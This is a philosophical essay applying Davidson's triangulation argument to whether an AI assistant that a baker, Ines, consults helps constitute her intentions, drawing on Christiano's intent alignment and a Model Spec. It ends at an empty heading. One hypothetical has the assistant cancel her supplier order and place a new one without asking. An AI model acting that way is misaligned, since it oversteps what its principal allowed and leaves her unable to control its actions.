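# Davidson's triangulation argument and whether an AI interpreter helps to constitute a person's intentions

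## What does it mean to ask whether an AI helps to make up a person's intentions?

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher who wrote on action, language and the mind. In his later work he argued that nobody can have a thought about anything in particular without having interacted with another creature and a world they share. He called this triangulation. Philosophers have mostly discussed the argument as a claim about language and knowledge, but it also bears on the use of AI. Many people now talk their plans through with an AI system, and developers want such systems to do what the person intends. If Davidson was right about how thoughts come to be about one thing rather than another, then the system a person talks to most might help to make up that person's intentions, beyond giving them ideas.

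Suppose Ines owns a bakery and tells her AI assistant that she wants to "keep it local". That could mean (A) staying a one-neighbourhood shop or (B) buying from nearby suppliers. At this point she has one shop, and she buys flour from a national wholesaler because the previous owner did. For the next eighteen months she discusses her plans almost only with the assistant. It compares mills within fifty kilometres, drafts a letter to a dairy and works out what a second shop across town would cost. By the end Ines plainly intends B. She has signed a contract with a mill and is reading the lease on the second shop. When an old friend remarks that she used to want to keep it local, she answers that she is doing exactly that.

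Perhaps she meant B all along and the assistant discovered this. Or perhaps she had no settled plan, or even intended A, and the conversations persuaded her to do B, as another person might have. A stranger possibility is that the assistant took her words to mean B, she continued the conversation on that basis, and this exchange is part of what makes her intention an intention to do B at all. It isn't obvious that reading the transcript of their conversations would let us distinguish these possibilities.

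### The standard for the assistant

In AI safety, an AI system's principal is the person it acts for. Ines is the principal here. An AI system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its principal intends. The definition goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

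Christiano meant this to describe the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Suppose A goes to the shop for apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. On his account, A is still aligned, because it is trying to do "what H wants" and is only mistaken about what that is. (Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, A would be aligned only if it were trying to buy oranges.) An aligned system would also try to clear up such doubts in the way H wants, weighing how much the choice matters to H against how annoying it would be to ask. So an assistant that sincerely took Ines to mean A when she meant B would have made a mistake but would still count as aligned.

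The apples case works because H already likes oranges when A sets out for the shop, and A's guess doesn't change that. Ines's case is hard because it isn't clear that her first remark expresses anything already settled in this way. Christiano wrote that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and that saying what the phrase means is part of the alignment problem. But he left that work undone, and in the example he chose, what H wants is fixed.

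Developers have since written similar standards. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as instructions, so that they can use good judgment when the instructions don't cover a situation. The company calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other "contextual evidence" should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. These are goals, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook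 around five core values*.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which OpenAI tries to avoid two failures. The first is a model that follows instructions only literally, which is least useful in the cases its user did not foresee. The second is a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which puts its own judgment in place of the user's. The model may point out that the user could regret an angry email, but predicting that she will change her mind does not entitle it to act as if she already had.

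This guidance is sensible, and it assumes that the user's intention is separate from the model's view of it, since evidence has to be evidence of something. In Ines's case, nearly all the contextual evidence consists of her conversations with the assistant itself. The assistant proposed B to her rather than deciding anything privately, she went along with it, and each later exchange built on the one before.

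### What Davidson took an intention to be

Beliefs, desires and intentions have content. The content of a thought is what it is about and what would make it true or, for an intention, what would count as carrying it out. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example that believing there is eggplant for dinner means holding that proposition true, while desiring it means wanting it to be true. The same three words go with both A and B, but the two intentions have different conditions of success. Ines will have carried out A if there is still just the one shop in ten years' time, wherever the flour comes from, and B if the flour comes from nearby, however many shops she has by then.

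Davidson's account of intention began with how we explain actions. Someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes the switch will turn it on. Davidson called this combination of a belief and a desire, or some other favourable attitude, her primary reason, and held that it both makes sense of the action and causes it. The same hand movement may also alert a prowler. She has then done only one thing, but she turned on the light intentionally and alerted the prowler unintentionally, so whether an action is intentional depends on how one describes it.

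At first Davidson did not treat intentions as a kind of mental state separate from belief and desire. Lepore and Ludwig (2004) explain in *Donald Davidson* that he later changed his view and identified an intention with an all-out judgment in favour of an action. He contrasted this with a judgment that rests on the considerations so far available, just as an estimate of probability rests on the evidence so far. Ines might judge that a single shop would be wiser, given everything she has thought about, and still make an all-out judgment in favour of the second shop, which would be her intention.

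On both versions, a person can have an intention only if they also have many related beliefs and desires. Lepore and Ludwig write that an observer can pick out even a single belief or desire only by seeing it within a system of others with related contents. To intend to buy from nearby suppliers, Ines must have some idea of who they are and what buying from them would do for the bakery, and she must want something that buying from them would help achieve. Many of those beliefs came out of her conversations with the assistant over the eighteen months, and nobody need dispute that the assistant influenced her in this way.

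### How an interpreter gets at it

To explain how anyone could tell what a speaker such as Ines means, Davidson adapted a thought experiment from his teacher W. V. O. Quine. In this thought experiment, called radical interpretation, someone works out a speaker's meanings and attitudes with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of the speaker's mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the standard case, in which a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai!" The interpreter watches until she has enough instances to conclude that speakers of this language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She takes this as evidence that the sentence *is* true just when there is a rabbit in view. But what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and she knows neither. A man who says "Gavagai!" at an empty bush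 may mean something else by the word, or he may think he saw a rabbit. Davidson held that understanding one's neighbours is the same task with better information, so radical interpretation also covers a baker who says "keep it local".

The interpreter must assume that the speaker is largely consistent, and largely right about plain matters such as whether there is a rabbit in front of him. This assumption is called charity. She should still attribute a false belief to him when what she knows of his history makes that more reasonable. Davidson thought charity was necessary because a creature without enough consistency in its behaviour has no thoughts to interpret. In Ines's first week, her behaviour is perfectly sensible on either interpretation, so charity helps very little. It helps a great deal once she has signed with the mill and is reading a lease across town, because interpreting her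 as intending A would then mean that she was wrecking her own plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Davidson's account of interpretation as an account of how content is determined, as well as a method for finding out what people think. On this view, beliefs and meanings are patterns in the whole of a person's behaviour, not separate items behind it. Philosophers call this kind of position interpretationism. It holds that what a person thinks and intends depends on how a suitable interpreter would make sense of that person. In this general form, interpretationism doesn't require an interpreter to actually be present, and it doesn't make an actual interpreter's opinion correct. Davidson also accepted that several interpretations can fit all the evidence equally well, which makes it less obvious what a suitable interpreter would settle.

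Davidson was an externalist too: he held that content depends partly on things outside the thinker's body, such as objects, history or other people. In his best-known illustration, Swampman, lightning strikes a swamp, reduces Davidson's body to its elements and at the same moment turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica behaves just as he did, but Davidson denied that it has thoughts or that its words mean anything, because it has no history of dealings with the things and people those thoughts would be about. Many readers find this hard to accept, and Davidson himself came to regret the example. Still, it vividly illustrates the externalist claim that two bodies can match in every detail while only one of them has thoughts.

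### Causing and constituting

The question about Ines depends on the difference between causing something and being part of what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* uses the example of a mosquito bite. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a physically identical mark made by a surgeon would not be one. The mosquito is therefore part of what makes the mark a mosquito bite. Radiation can cause cancer, but it is not part of what cancer is, because cancer is a condition of the body and a tumour with a different cause is still a tumour.

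One person's mind can act on another's as radiation acts on the body. Davidson imagined growing a beautiful flower because he wanted someone to come into his garden. A passer-by sees it and craves a closer look. Davidson's desire caused the craving, but it seems to be no part of what the craving is. The passer-by could have had the same craving if the flower had seeded itself.

A mosquito causes the mark it leaves and also helps to make it a mosquito bite, so causing and constituting do not exclude each other. In the bakery case, then, even strong proof that the assistant influenced Ines would leave open whether it also helped to constitute her intention. The constitutive claim is trivially true if we describe her state as "an intention formed with an assistant's help", since nobody could have *that* without an assistant. The claim worth arguing about concerns content. The question is whether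 Ines would still intend to buy from nearby suppliers if the assistant had played no part in the eighteen months but her body were as it is now. If she would, her intention is like the cancer. If she would not, or if there would be no saying what she intended, it is more like the bite.

The answer affects how we can judge the assistant. Suppose that in the sixth month, without asking, it cancels the wholesaler's standing order and places a trial order with a mill. Was it doing what Ines intended? If she had meant B from the start, her intention didn't depend on the assistant, and the assistant got it right. If the assistant had persuaded her to want B, there is still a fact about what she intended by the sixth month, and a critic can compare it with what she intended before and object to the pressure. But if the assistant's six months of treating her words as B are part of what makes it true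 that she intends B, anyone who checks the order against her intention is checking the assistant's conduct partly against itself. An assistant that had spent those months treating her words as A might have passed the same check by leaving the wholesaler's order alone. Christiano's condition doesn't prevent this, since both assistants could have been sincerely trying throughout to do what Ines wanted.

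## How does triangulation give a thought its content?

Whether the assistant helps make Ines's intention an intention to do B depends on what could make any thought a thought about one thing rather than another. Davidson's proposed answer is triangulation. In his essay collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he describes it as two or more creatures responding at the same time to something in their surroundings and to each other's responses. He developed the idea piecemeal over nearly twenty years and acknowledged its gaps. He wrote that his reasons for tying thought to language were nothing like a "demonstration or proof", and they rested partly on what he thought we know about creatures like ourselves.

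Davidson introduced triangulation in 1982, at the end of "Rational Animals", as an analogy with surveying. He wrote that if he were bolted to the earth, he would know that an object lay somewhere along a line in front of him, but often not how far away it was. A surveyor who can move takes a second sighting from somewhere else, and the object is where the two lines cross. Davidson thought a creature whose responses nobody shares is like the man who cannot move. At first he used the analogy to explain how anyone gets the idea that things may not be as they seem. By the early 1990s he was also using it to explain how a thought comes to be about a particular thing, which is the easier place to start.

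### Which thing is the thought about?

One premise of the argument is that the simplest thoughts get their content from whatever typically causes them. In "Epistemology Externalized" (1991), Davidson imagines someone who says "ratón" whenever a mouse appears nearby in good light. An interpreter who finds that mice regularly prompt the word, and that nothing else does, should conclude that the speaker is saying there is a mouse. If the speaker also says it when he sees a mechanical mouse, the interpreter can show him the mechanism and see whether he still says it. On this view, in basic cases like this one, which concept we have is determined by the things we apply it to. We don't first form the concept of a mouse and then discover what it applies to. Davidson called this view perceptual externalism, and other philosophers, notably Tyler Burge, also held it.

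Most thoughts are less basic, and nobody needs a separate triangle for every word. Someone who has never encountered a guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, can still think about guanacos because they have concepts such as llama and animal. Those concepts must eventually lead back to things the person has encountered and, as Verheggen stresses in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (2017), encountered together with somebody else.

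This premise faces a problem, because nothing has just one cause. Suppose a child sees a table and says "table". Light travelled from the table to the child's eyes, stimulated the retina and set off signals in the optic nerve, and each of these events helped to cause the word. So did the carpenter who built the table, and Davidson remarks in "Externalisms" (2001) that the chain goes back to the Big Bang. We therefore have to say which link in the chain the child's word is about. Even if we choose the table, we still have to say which aspect of it matters, since the table is also a piece of furniture, a brown thing and a flat surface. In "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), Davidson says that the cause is indeterminate in both distance and width. Verheggen calls these the distance problem and the aspect problem.

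If we had to pick one link in the causal chain as what a thought is about, the nearest seems the best candidate. In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson considers a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. The dog would also salivate if we made the air near its ears vibrate in the same way without a bell, or if we stimulated the right nerve endings directly. But it would not salivate at a real bell if something blocked the sound. So if we go by reliability, the dog is responding to events in its own ears, and by the same reasoning the child's word "table" is about patterns on the retina. *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity* (James 2016) traces the idea of triangulation to Davidson's long dispute with his teacher Quine, who thought that what matters for meaning is the stimulation of the sense organs, while Davidson thought it is the object.

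Why, then, does everyone say that the child is responding to tables? Davidson's answer is that we do so because it comes naturally to us. We group tables together without effort, but we would struggle to say what all the retinal patterns that tables produce have in common, except that tables produce them. He then points out that the situation contains three patterns of similarity:

- The child finds tables similar, and we can tell this from the child's making the same sound at each of them.
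- We find tables similar.
- We find the child's utterances of "table" similar.

We can draw one line from the child to whatever prompts the word, and another from us to whatever prompts our own response. Each person's retinas lie on only one of the lines, but the lines meet at the table, which is the common cause of both responses. *Externalisms* makes the same point about two creatures looking at a cow. Davidson observes that they share the cow, but not the activity in their brains or the light that enters their eyes.

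The argument also needs a third line, between us and the child. Davidson says that two creatures reacting to the same table would not be triangulating if neither noticed the other, just as two surveyors cannot fix a position if no signal passes between them. The third line also explains what makes two responses similar. We can tell that a creature treats two things as alike when it responds to them in similar ways, but this requires a standard for which responses count as similar. In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), Davidson argues that the creature's own responses cannot supply this standard and that it has to come from someone else who finds those responses alike, which is why he says that "it takes two to triangulate".

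Davidson claims that unless a second creature is responding to the first, there is no answer to the question of which object the first is responding to. He anticipated, and rejected, the reply that the child was responding to the table all along and that a second person only makes it possible to find this out. His claim is the most demanding in the argument, because it makes a second person necessary for a thought to have content, and not only for us to discover that content. Many critics think he has not justified it.

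He says much less about width. His "brief answer" is that the relevant aspect of the cause is the one that typically produces relevantly similar responses, and that these responses count as similar because other people find them so. This seems right but incomplete, because the place where the lines meet contains the table, its colour and its flat top, and both parties are looking at all of them. Teaching can narrow things down. If the teacher withholds her usual response when the child says "table" at a brown bookcase, but responds warmly when the child says it at a white table, enough such cases will rule out colour. Verheggen argues that shared reactions alone could never settle which aspect counts, because any collection of cases has endless features in common. On her reading, people can settle it only by talking, and in particular by having disagreements about what is in front of them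 that neither can win just by insisting. If so, nobody can determine what their words apply to without already having some idea of applying them wrongly.

### Where does the idea of being wrong come from?

In *The Problem of Objectivity*, Davidson (1995) reserves the word "concept" for creatures that can make mistakes from their own point of view, and not only from an observer's. In his example, an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food, because it has only done what that stimulus makes earthworms do. To see why he requires the capacity for error, suppose someone says "cow" at both cows and very convincing fake cows. Davidson points out in *Externalisms* that there is nothing wrong with a concept that covers both, so we could describe her as having that broader concept and making no mistakes. To say that she has taken a fake cow for a real one, we must already suppose that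 she has the concept of a cow and understands that this might not be one.

So where does that understanding come from? In "Rational Animals", Davidson offers what he calls an "argument", in quotation marks, for the view that it comes from language. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature cannot have any propositional attitude, including an intention, without having beliefs.
2. It cannot have beliefs without having the concept of belief.
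3. To have the concept of belief, it must have the concept of objective truth, that is, of how things are whatever anyone thinks.
4. It can get the concept of objective truth only by communicating with others in language.

Davidson uses an example about surprise to support the claim that believers need the concept of belief. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He could simply stop believing in the coin, as a merely startled creature might. To be surprised, he must notice that what he believed before differs from what he believes now, which requires a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that having any single belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that any creature with such a stock can be surprised in this way. The example also involves objective truth, because his belief was true only if there was a coin in the pocket, however sure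 he felt.

The example is convincing about surprise. Davidson mostly asserts the further claim that anything with beliefs must be capable of surprise, and he concedes that his reasoning can be challenged at several points. He argues that communication through language is enough to give us the concept of objective truth, since I can understand or disagree with someone only if we are both thinking about the same things in a world we share. But he also needs to show that there is no other way to get the concept, and here he is most candid: "I confess I do not know how to show this." He offers instead the analogy of the man bolted to the earth.

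In later essays Davidson tried to describe how a second creature could make error possible. In his most detailed example, from *Externalisms*, a lioness stalks a gazelle, changing course to intercept it as it tries to evade her. Davidson, looking on, says that she is after the gazelle, but he bases this on what catches his own attention. If a second lioness joins the hunt, he can match her movements with those of the first and look for what both are responding to. This gives him a less arbitrary reason to pick out the gazelle. It also lets him say, in the rare cases where their responses differ, that one of them is in error.

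At this stage, however, only the observer can draw the contrast between getting it right and getting it wrong. If one sunflower in a field faced away from the sun while the others faced towards it, we could say that it had gone wrong, but this would mean nothing to the sunflower, and adding more sunflowers would not help. Davidson therefore insists that the contrast must be available to the creatures themselves. He thinks it becomes available when the lionesses cooperate to corner their prey, because each can then keep track of the gazelle in two ways, by looking at it and by watching her companion. These usually agree, and when they don't, she can register the disagreement without a third party to point it out.

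The requirement follows from what Davidson means by a concept. If only an onlooker could tell that a response was out of place, the creature would merely have a disposition that the onlooker found odd. Davidson makes the same point in "The Emergence of Thought", where he discusses monkeys that make different sounds for snakes, eagles and lions. A monkey that hears the sound for an eagle comes to expect an eagle. Sometimes there isn't one, and Davidson says this failure of expectation introduces the possibility of error. In a 1999 reply that James quotes, he calls such exceptions "the entering wedge for correction".

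Even so, Davidson did not think that these monkeys had beliefs, or that they could be wrong in the way that a person can. He also did not think that the triangle shows which party is wrong when two responses differ. He says that his aim is to make sense of there being a standard at all, not to say where it lies. The other party may be mistaken, so agreement with others doesn't make a response true. James also notes that Davidson tends to mention the ideas of error and objective truth together, as if a creature that had one must have the other, but never seems to argue for the connection.

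### What language adds

The lionesses meet a condition that Davidson thinks is necessary for thought, but it isn't sufficient. In "The Second Person", he adds that to have the concept of a table, a person must recognise that she, someone like her and the table form a triangle. She can know that the other person is reacting to the same table only by knowing that he has the same table in mind, and he must know the same about her. Davidson thinks that two people can know this about each other only if each can speak and be understood. He therefore says that language forms the base line of the triangle, which in surveying is the measured distance between two observation points. He gives this explanation in two paragraphs, which he calls "hasty remarks" that indicate the work still to be done.

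The two people don't have to speak the same language. Davidson thought that if he spoke English and you spoke Sherpa, you could still come to understand each other, even if there were nobody else in the world. But the two people do have to naturally group things in much the same way. Otherwise a teacher couldn't train a child to say "table", because the child's responses to things the teacher finds similar wouldn't seem similar to her. Davidson concludes that nobody can be a speaker unless there are others "enough like oneself", a condition that is relevant when one of the parties is a machine.

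None of this explains how creatures without thoughts come to have them. Davidson calls language an unhelpful answer to the question of what the triangle lacks, because anything that has a language can already think. Saying what to add without mentioning thought would amount to analyzing thought in simpler terms, and he didn't expect anyone to find such an analysis. The difference between how a learner and a teacher go on leaves room for the idea of error, but he says that how that idea arises is "probably beyond our powers to tell". Elsewhere he adds that we have words for describing mindless things and thinkers, but none for the half-formed minds in between.

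Verheggen accepts that this makes the account circular, though not viciously so. We can say that people have settled what their words mean by talking to each other about the things around them, as long as we don't claim to explain how they could talk in the first place. The child who learns "table" therefore illustrates a condition every thinker must have met. Davidson agreed that conditioning alone can't produce a thought, so that point is a poor objection to his account.

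### The teacher's part in the content

The claim that an interpreter may help to constitute a thought comes mainly from a remark in "Epistemology Externalized". Davidson describes a learner who makes sounds in certain situations and gets a reward when the teacher finds them appropriate. Both respond to the situation and to each other. Davidson says that all of these relations are causal, but adds that the teacher's role in determining the content of the learner's thoughts is "not just the 'determine' of causality".

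A teacher helps to cause a child's thoughts about tables, in the ordinary sense that the child would not have had them without some such training. She also responds to the same tables as the child does. The child's response has many causes, including the table, the light and the child's nerve endings. On Davidson's account, the table gives the response its content because it is the cause that teacher and child share. If they shared none of the causes, there would be no grounds for choosing the table over the others.

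In this respect the teacher is like the mosquito, which both causes the bite and helps to make it a bite, and unlike the gardener, who only caused the passer-by's craving. Davidson concludes the essay by saying that a state of mind is the state it is because of a causal interplay between the thinker, the others the thinker communicates with and a world they know they share. In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" he adds that having a thought is necessarily an individual matter but that its content is not.

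Fergestad (2026), in *Triangulation and Ethics*, reports the philosopher Jeff Malpas's reading that triangulation establishes content rather than merely operating on content that is already there. Malpas takes this to be a claim about what content is, as well as about how we know it. Fergestad finds the reading convincing but notes that others contest it. Davidson's own words seem to support it. In his introduction to the essays, he denies that triangulation is a matter of one person grasping a meaning that already exists, and says that it "bestows a content on language". He also says that there is *no answer* to what a solitary creature is responding to, which is hard to explain if he was concerned only with how we find out.

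The teacher does not decide what the child means. In *Externalisms*, Davidson says that a teacher may think she is passing on a meaning the word already has, but for the learner the sound is only now getting a meaning. Suppose the teacher mistakes some fake cows for real ones and uses them to teach the word "cow". Davidson says that, from the learner's point of view, the word must apply to those first examples, even though the teacher is at fault by everybody else's standards. What the teacher means by the word is irrelevant to what the child means. She contributes to the content through what she and the child respond to together, and she could contribute just as much while being quite wrong about what the child means.

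Davidson seems to give the teacher more authority in a 1998 essay, where he imagines two people who can already speak looking at a bird. One asks what it is, and the other answers, "A cormorant." The learner already has plenty of concepts that might go with the new word, and Davidson says that only the teacher can determine which is right. I don't think the two examples have to conflict. The learner here presumably wants to use the word as the teacher does, and so has a reason to defer to him, while a child who is learning to speak has no such intention yet.

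### From tables to intentions

Most of these examples concern words and beliefs, but Davidson says twice in "The Second Person" that the argument covers intentions too, because nobody can intend anything without the concept of a truth that others share. This has some plausibility, since whether someone carries out an intention is usually as objective as whether a belief is true. Davidson says elsewhere that if he returns a serve and the ball goes long, he has failed in one intention even though he hit the ball intentionally. To intend something, a person must understand that this kind of failure is possible.

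*Externalisms* describes an African bird that craves honey but can't break into a hive. It flies over human honey-hunters to show them where a hive is, correcting their course when necessary, and afterwards the hunters share the honey with it. A person who did this would obviously intend to lead the hunters to the hive. But Davidson sees no ground for attributing an intention to the bird, because nothing suggests that it has the idea of failing to do what it intends.

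An intention can't get its content quite as the word "table" does, because an intention is often about something that doesn't exist yet. Ines's second shop cannot have caused her to plan it. The common cause must therefore shape the intention's content indirectly, through the beliefs and concepts that the intention involves. Davidson holds that intentions, like all the other attitudes, depend on beliefs for their content. A man who plans an evening at the opera needs some idea of what an opera is and must believe that he can get there. If the concepts in these beliefs get their content from triangulation, then so does the intention.

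Some of these beliefs contribute more to the content of a thought than others. Davidson says that his belief that it is raining today contributes almost nothing to the content of most of his other beliefs about rain, whereas his belief about how rain forms contributes a great deal. He sees no sharp line between the two cases. Similarly, what Ines believes about this month's flour prices probably contributes little to the content of her intention, but what she counts as a nearby supplier contributes a lot. The assistant gave her information about prices and also compared mills within fifty kilometres.

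Ines had the concepts of a shop, a supplier and flour long before she had an assistant. On Davidson's account, she owes them to the people who taught her to speak and to the things they looked at together. If anyone helped to constitute her intention as the teacher helps to constitute the child's thought about tables, they did. The assistant came in later, when the question was which of her existing concepts "keep it local" expressed. Ines is therefore more like the person asking about the cormorant than the child learning "table", except that there was no object to point at and the phrase in question was her own.

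## Does the argument show that a second person is needed?

On Davidson's account, the people who taught Ines to speak helped to make her concepts what they are. This depends on his claim that without a second creature, nothing would determine what the first is thinking about. If a creature could think without a second one, other people might only cause our thoughts and help us to express them. Anyone who believed that the assistant did more than this for Ines would then need a different argument. Several philosophers have argued that Davidson gave no good reason to believe that a second creature is needed.

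### What would a second creature add?

Davidson placed the object of a thought where two causal lines meet. Ludwig (2011) objects in *Triangulation Triangulated* that they meet in many places. Suppose two people watching the television news both cry out. The picture on the screen caused both cries, but so did the signal that produced it, the studio that sent the signal and the distant event the studio was reporting. Davidson once suggested choosing the "nearest mutual cause". Ludwig (2020) replies in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* that for the two viewers this would be the light in front of the screen, which is the wrong answer.

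A second person doesn't settle which causes count as alike, either. Davidson answered that we go by what we naturally find similar. Ludwig agrees that this is how we interpret each other, but he thinks Davidson isn't entitled to rely on it. What strikes us as similar is a fact about our own minds, and Davidson wanted to derive a speaker's thoughts from facts that anyone could observe without assuming any thoughts.

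In his later paper, Ludwig turned the objection into a thought experiment. By a freak accident, sand, sea water and coconuts form an exact physical duplicate of you, named Robin, who wakes up alone on a desert island. She builds what looks like a shelter, arranges stones to spell HELP and mutters in apparent annoyance when she finds a blackberry bush bare. The obvious way to interpret her is as we would interpret you in her place. But suppose Davidson is right that some wildly different interpretation fits her behaviour just as well, so that nothing determines what she is thinking.

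Robin now meets Friday, a duplicate of your best friend who appeared in the same way on the other side of the island. They start to argue about whether this is the bush they picked last week. She says it is, because she remembers the rock shaped like a duck's head, and he says the rock by last week's bush looked like a rabbit. If a wild interpretation fitted Robin when she was alone, a corresponding one should have fitted Friday. The two obvious interpretations still work when the pair begin to talk, so the two wild ones should too, in which case having company has not settled which interpretations are correct.

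This is only an expectation, but Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, constructs an interpretation that behaves this way. On this interpretation, "banana" means the sort of stimulation that a banana is apt to produce in our senses, and "ripe" means being a stimulation that comes from something ripe. By his definitions, there is such a stimulation exactly when there is a banana, so "this banana is ripe" is true in the same circumstances as on the ordinary interpretation. He reinterprets remarks about other people's responses in a similar way. Two people could therefore argue about bananas indefinitely without saying anything that rules out the interpretation on which they are talking about stimulations.

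Davidson could answer that this isn't a problem. He accepted that nothing determines whether a speaker's word refers to bananas or to undetached parts of bananas, and he didn't conclude that the speaker has no thoughts. But Montminy asks why this sort of openness should prevent one person alone from having thoughts if it doesn't prevent two people from having them. Davidson doesn't seem to have a good answer, and the objection is especially damaging because it relies on his own view.

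In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen (2020) defends her own version of the argument, which requires that people be able to disagree as well as share reactions. In her view, a thinker has to settle for herself which causes count as alike, and she can't do this unless she can distinguish causes that seem alike to her from causes that really are. A thinker can therefore only acquire thoughts with a definite content and the idea of error together. A solitary creature can acquire neither, because no one else can disagree with it and so whatever seems right to it will be right.

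Verheggen thinks Ludwig is wrong to compare one creature with two from the outside, as if we could decide who has thoughts just by watching. She thinks we should instead grant the solitary creature thoughts for the sake of argument and ask whether it could then acquire the idea of error. If it couldn't, it never had thoughts. When we grant thoughts to a pair and ask the same question, she thinks we find that they could acquire the idea.

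This reply only partly meets Ludwig's point. It explains why counting common causes was the wrong test. It also means that another source for the idea of error would refute Davidson only if it could give thoughts a definite content too. But Ludwig asks what in the two creatures' behaviour, described without assuming that they think, supplies what was missing when Robin was alone. This is not a demand to explain thought in simpler terms. Talking to each other is a difference, but Verheggen doesn't show that it excludes the rival interpretations. Her defence therefore depends on whether a solitary creature, if we grant that it has thoughts, could discover that some of them were wrong.

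### The lifelong Crusoe

Defoe's Robinson Crusoe is no problem for Davidson, because Crusoe had talked to plenty of people before the shipwreck. The hard case is a Crusoe who has been alone all his life. In a footnote to "The Second Person", Davidson denies that this man speaks a language or has any thoughts. Saul Kripke based our talk of what a speaker means on agreement with a community, but Davidson would be satisfied if this Crusoe had once had a single companion of the right kind.

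Montminy, defending Davidson, rejects the natural objection that Crusoe must be thinking about bananas because they look to him like things out in the world. A banana doesn't seem to grow as he brings it closer, although its image on his retina does, and he can also recognise it by smell, taste and feel. Montminy replies that a brain in a vat might have exactly the same experiences without any bananas. He adds that the various stimulations also form a class, which predicts when Crusoe will say "banana" more reliably than the presence of bananas does.

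But Montminy then asks why Crusoe needs an actual companion. Suppose Crusoe says "banana" while looking at a banana shortly before he meets Friday, and again in an otherwise identical situation after they have got to know each other. Davidson has to say that only the later remark is about a banana. He doesn't claim that Friday has taught Crusoe to direct his attention outwards, so the only relevant difference is that they have met. Montminy sees no reason why this should matter. He thinks it should be enough that a suitable interpreter *would* have identified the banana as the cause. He concludes that Davidson's arguments show at most that a thinker must be capable of triangulating, not that the thinker must have done it.

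An externalist can answer part of this, since the mosquito bite and Swampman illustrate how history can matter in the way Montminy finds puzzling. But Crusoe, unlike Swampman, has spent a lifetime among bananas, and a general appeal to history doesn't explain why he also needs a history with another person.

Briscoe (2007), in *Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World*, suggests that the history of Crusoe's ancestors could determine what he is thinking about, without a second person. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains what a mental state represents by asking what must be so in the world for the state to do its biological job. A state that makes Crusoe reach out is useful to him if there is a banana in front of him, but not if there is only a banana-like pattern on his retina. This would settle how far away the object of his thought is without Friday. It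 might not settle whether Crusoe is thinking of bananas or of sweet food in general, and it wouldn't help Robin, who has no ancestors. But Davidson claimed that nobody could think alone, so Crusoe would still be a counterexample.

### Learning about error alone

Davidson's other reason for denying thoughts to the lifelong Crusoe is that Crusoe could never acquire the idea of being wrong. Montminy describes three ways he might. A stick half under water looks bent to him, but from another angle it looks straight. Every stone he throws into the pond sinks, until one day the pond is frozen and the stone bounces. A horse in the distance seems to have three legs, and he can imagine that it would seem to have four from somewhere else. Ludwig adds the case of someone who sees what looks like a man on a hillside, walks closer for two minutes and finds a withered tree. Unless he believes that men can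 turn into trees, he has to give up one of his beliefs, and the idea that he was mistaken would be useful to him.

Each of these examples involves two perspectives on the same thing, which Davidson said the idea of error requires. Both perspectives belong to one creature at different times.

*Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), by Robert Myers and Verheggen, replies to cases like these. *Triangulation* (2021), a blog post about the book, quotes it at length. A solitary creature sets out for the bush where she has always found blackberries, but finds none. Perhaps the berries have gone, or perhaps she took a wrong turn and this is another bush. Myers and Verheggen argue that whichever she concludes will be correct according to her, because she has nobody else to satisfy. They add that, to learn from her disappointment, she would first have to understand that two of her reactions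 contradict each other and don't merely differ. On this view, critics take for granted the understanding that Davidson was trying to explain.

The blog post responds by giving her a map that shows how many paces there are between the trees. The nearby trees should be where the map shows them unless she took a wrong turn. She may settle on one explanation and later find evidence against it. This evidence will never be conclusive, but neither is the evidence scientists have, and nobody infers from this that scientists can't be wrong.

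It is also unclear how another person could help a creature who lacked the idea of contradiction. Briscoe imagines a solitary creature who has only "schmeliefs", which are like beliefs except that they aren't about anything. If she then meets someone, that person's words and gestures will only cause more schmeliefs. When the two respond differently to a bush, this shows that they are disposed to make different noises, but it shows that one of them is mistaken only if the noises already mean something.

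Verheggen could reply that the map helps only if something settles what the solitary creature counts as the same bush, or as forty paces. This is a better reply than the charge that her critics assume what they need to prove. If the creature can adjust these standards whenever it likes, no result will ever show that it was wrong. The worry is serious, but it also applies to two people, because they might adjust their standards together without noticing. Davidson denied that agreement makes a response true. If he was right, two people can agree and both be wrong, and what makes them wrong can't be either person's judgment. Whatever does make them wrong might also make a solitary creature wrong.

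A second person is still an excellent help in discovering one's mistakes, but Davidson needed the much stronger claim that nobody could have the idea of a mistake without other people. Because he claimed this was impossible, he had to show what is wrong with stories like that of the frozen pond, and neither he nor his defenders have quite done so.

### Animals and infants

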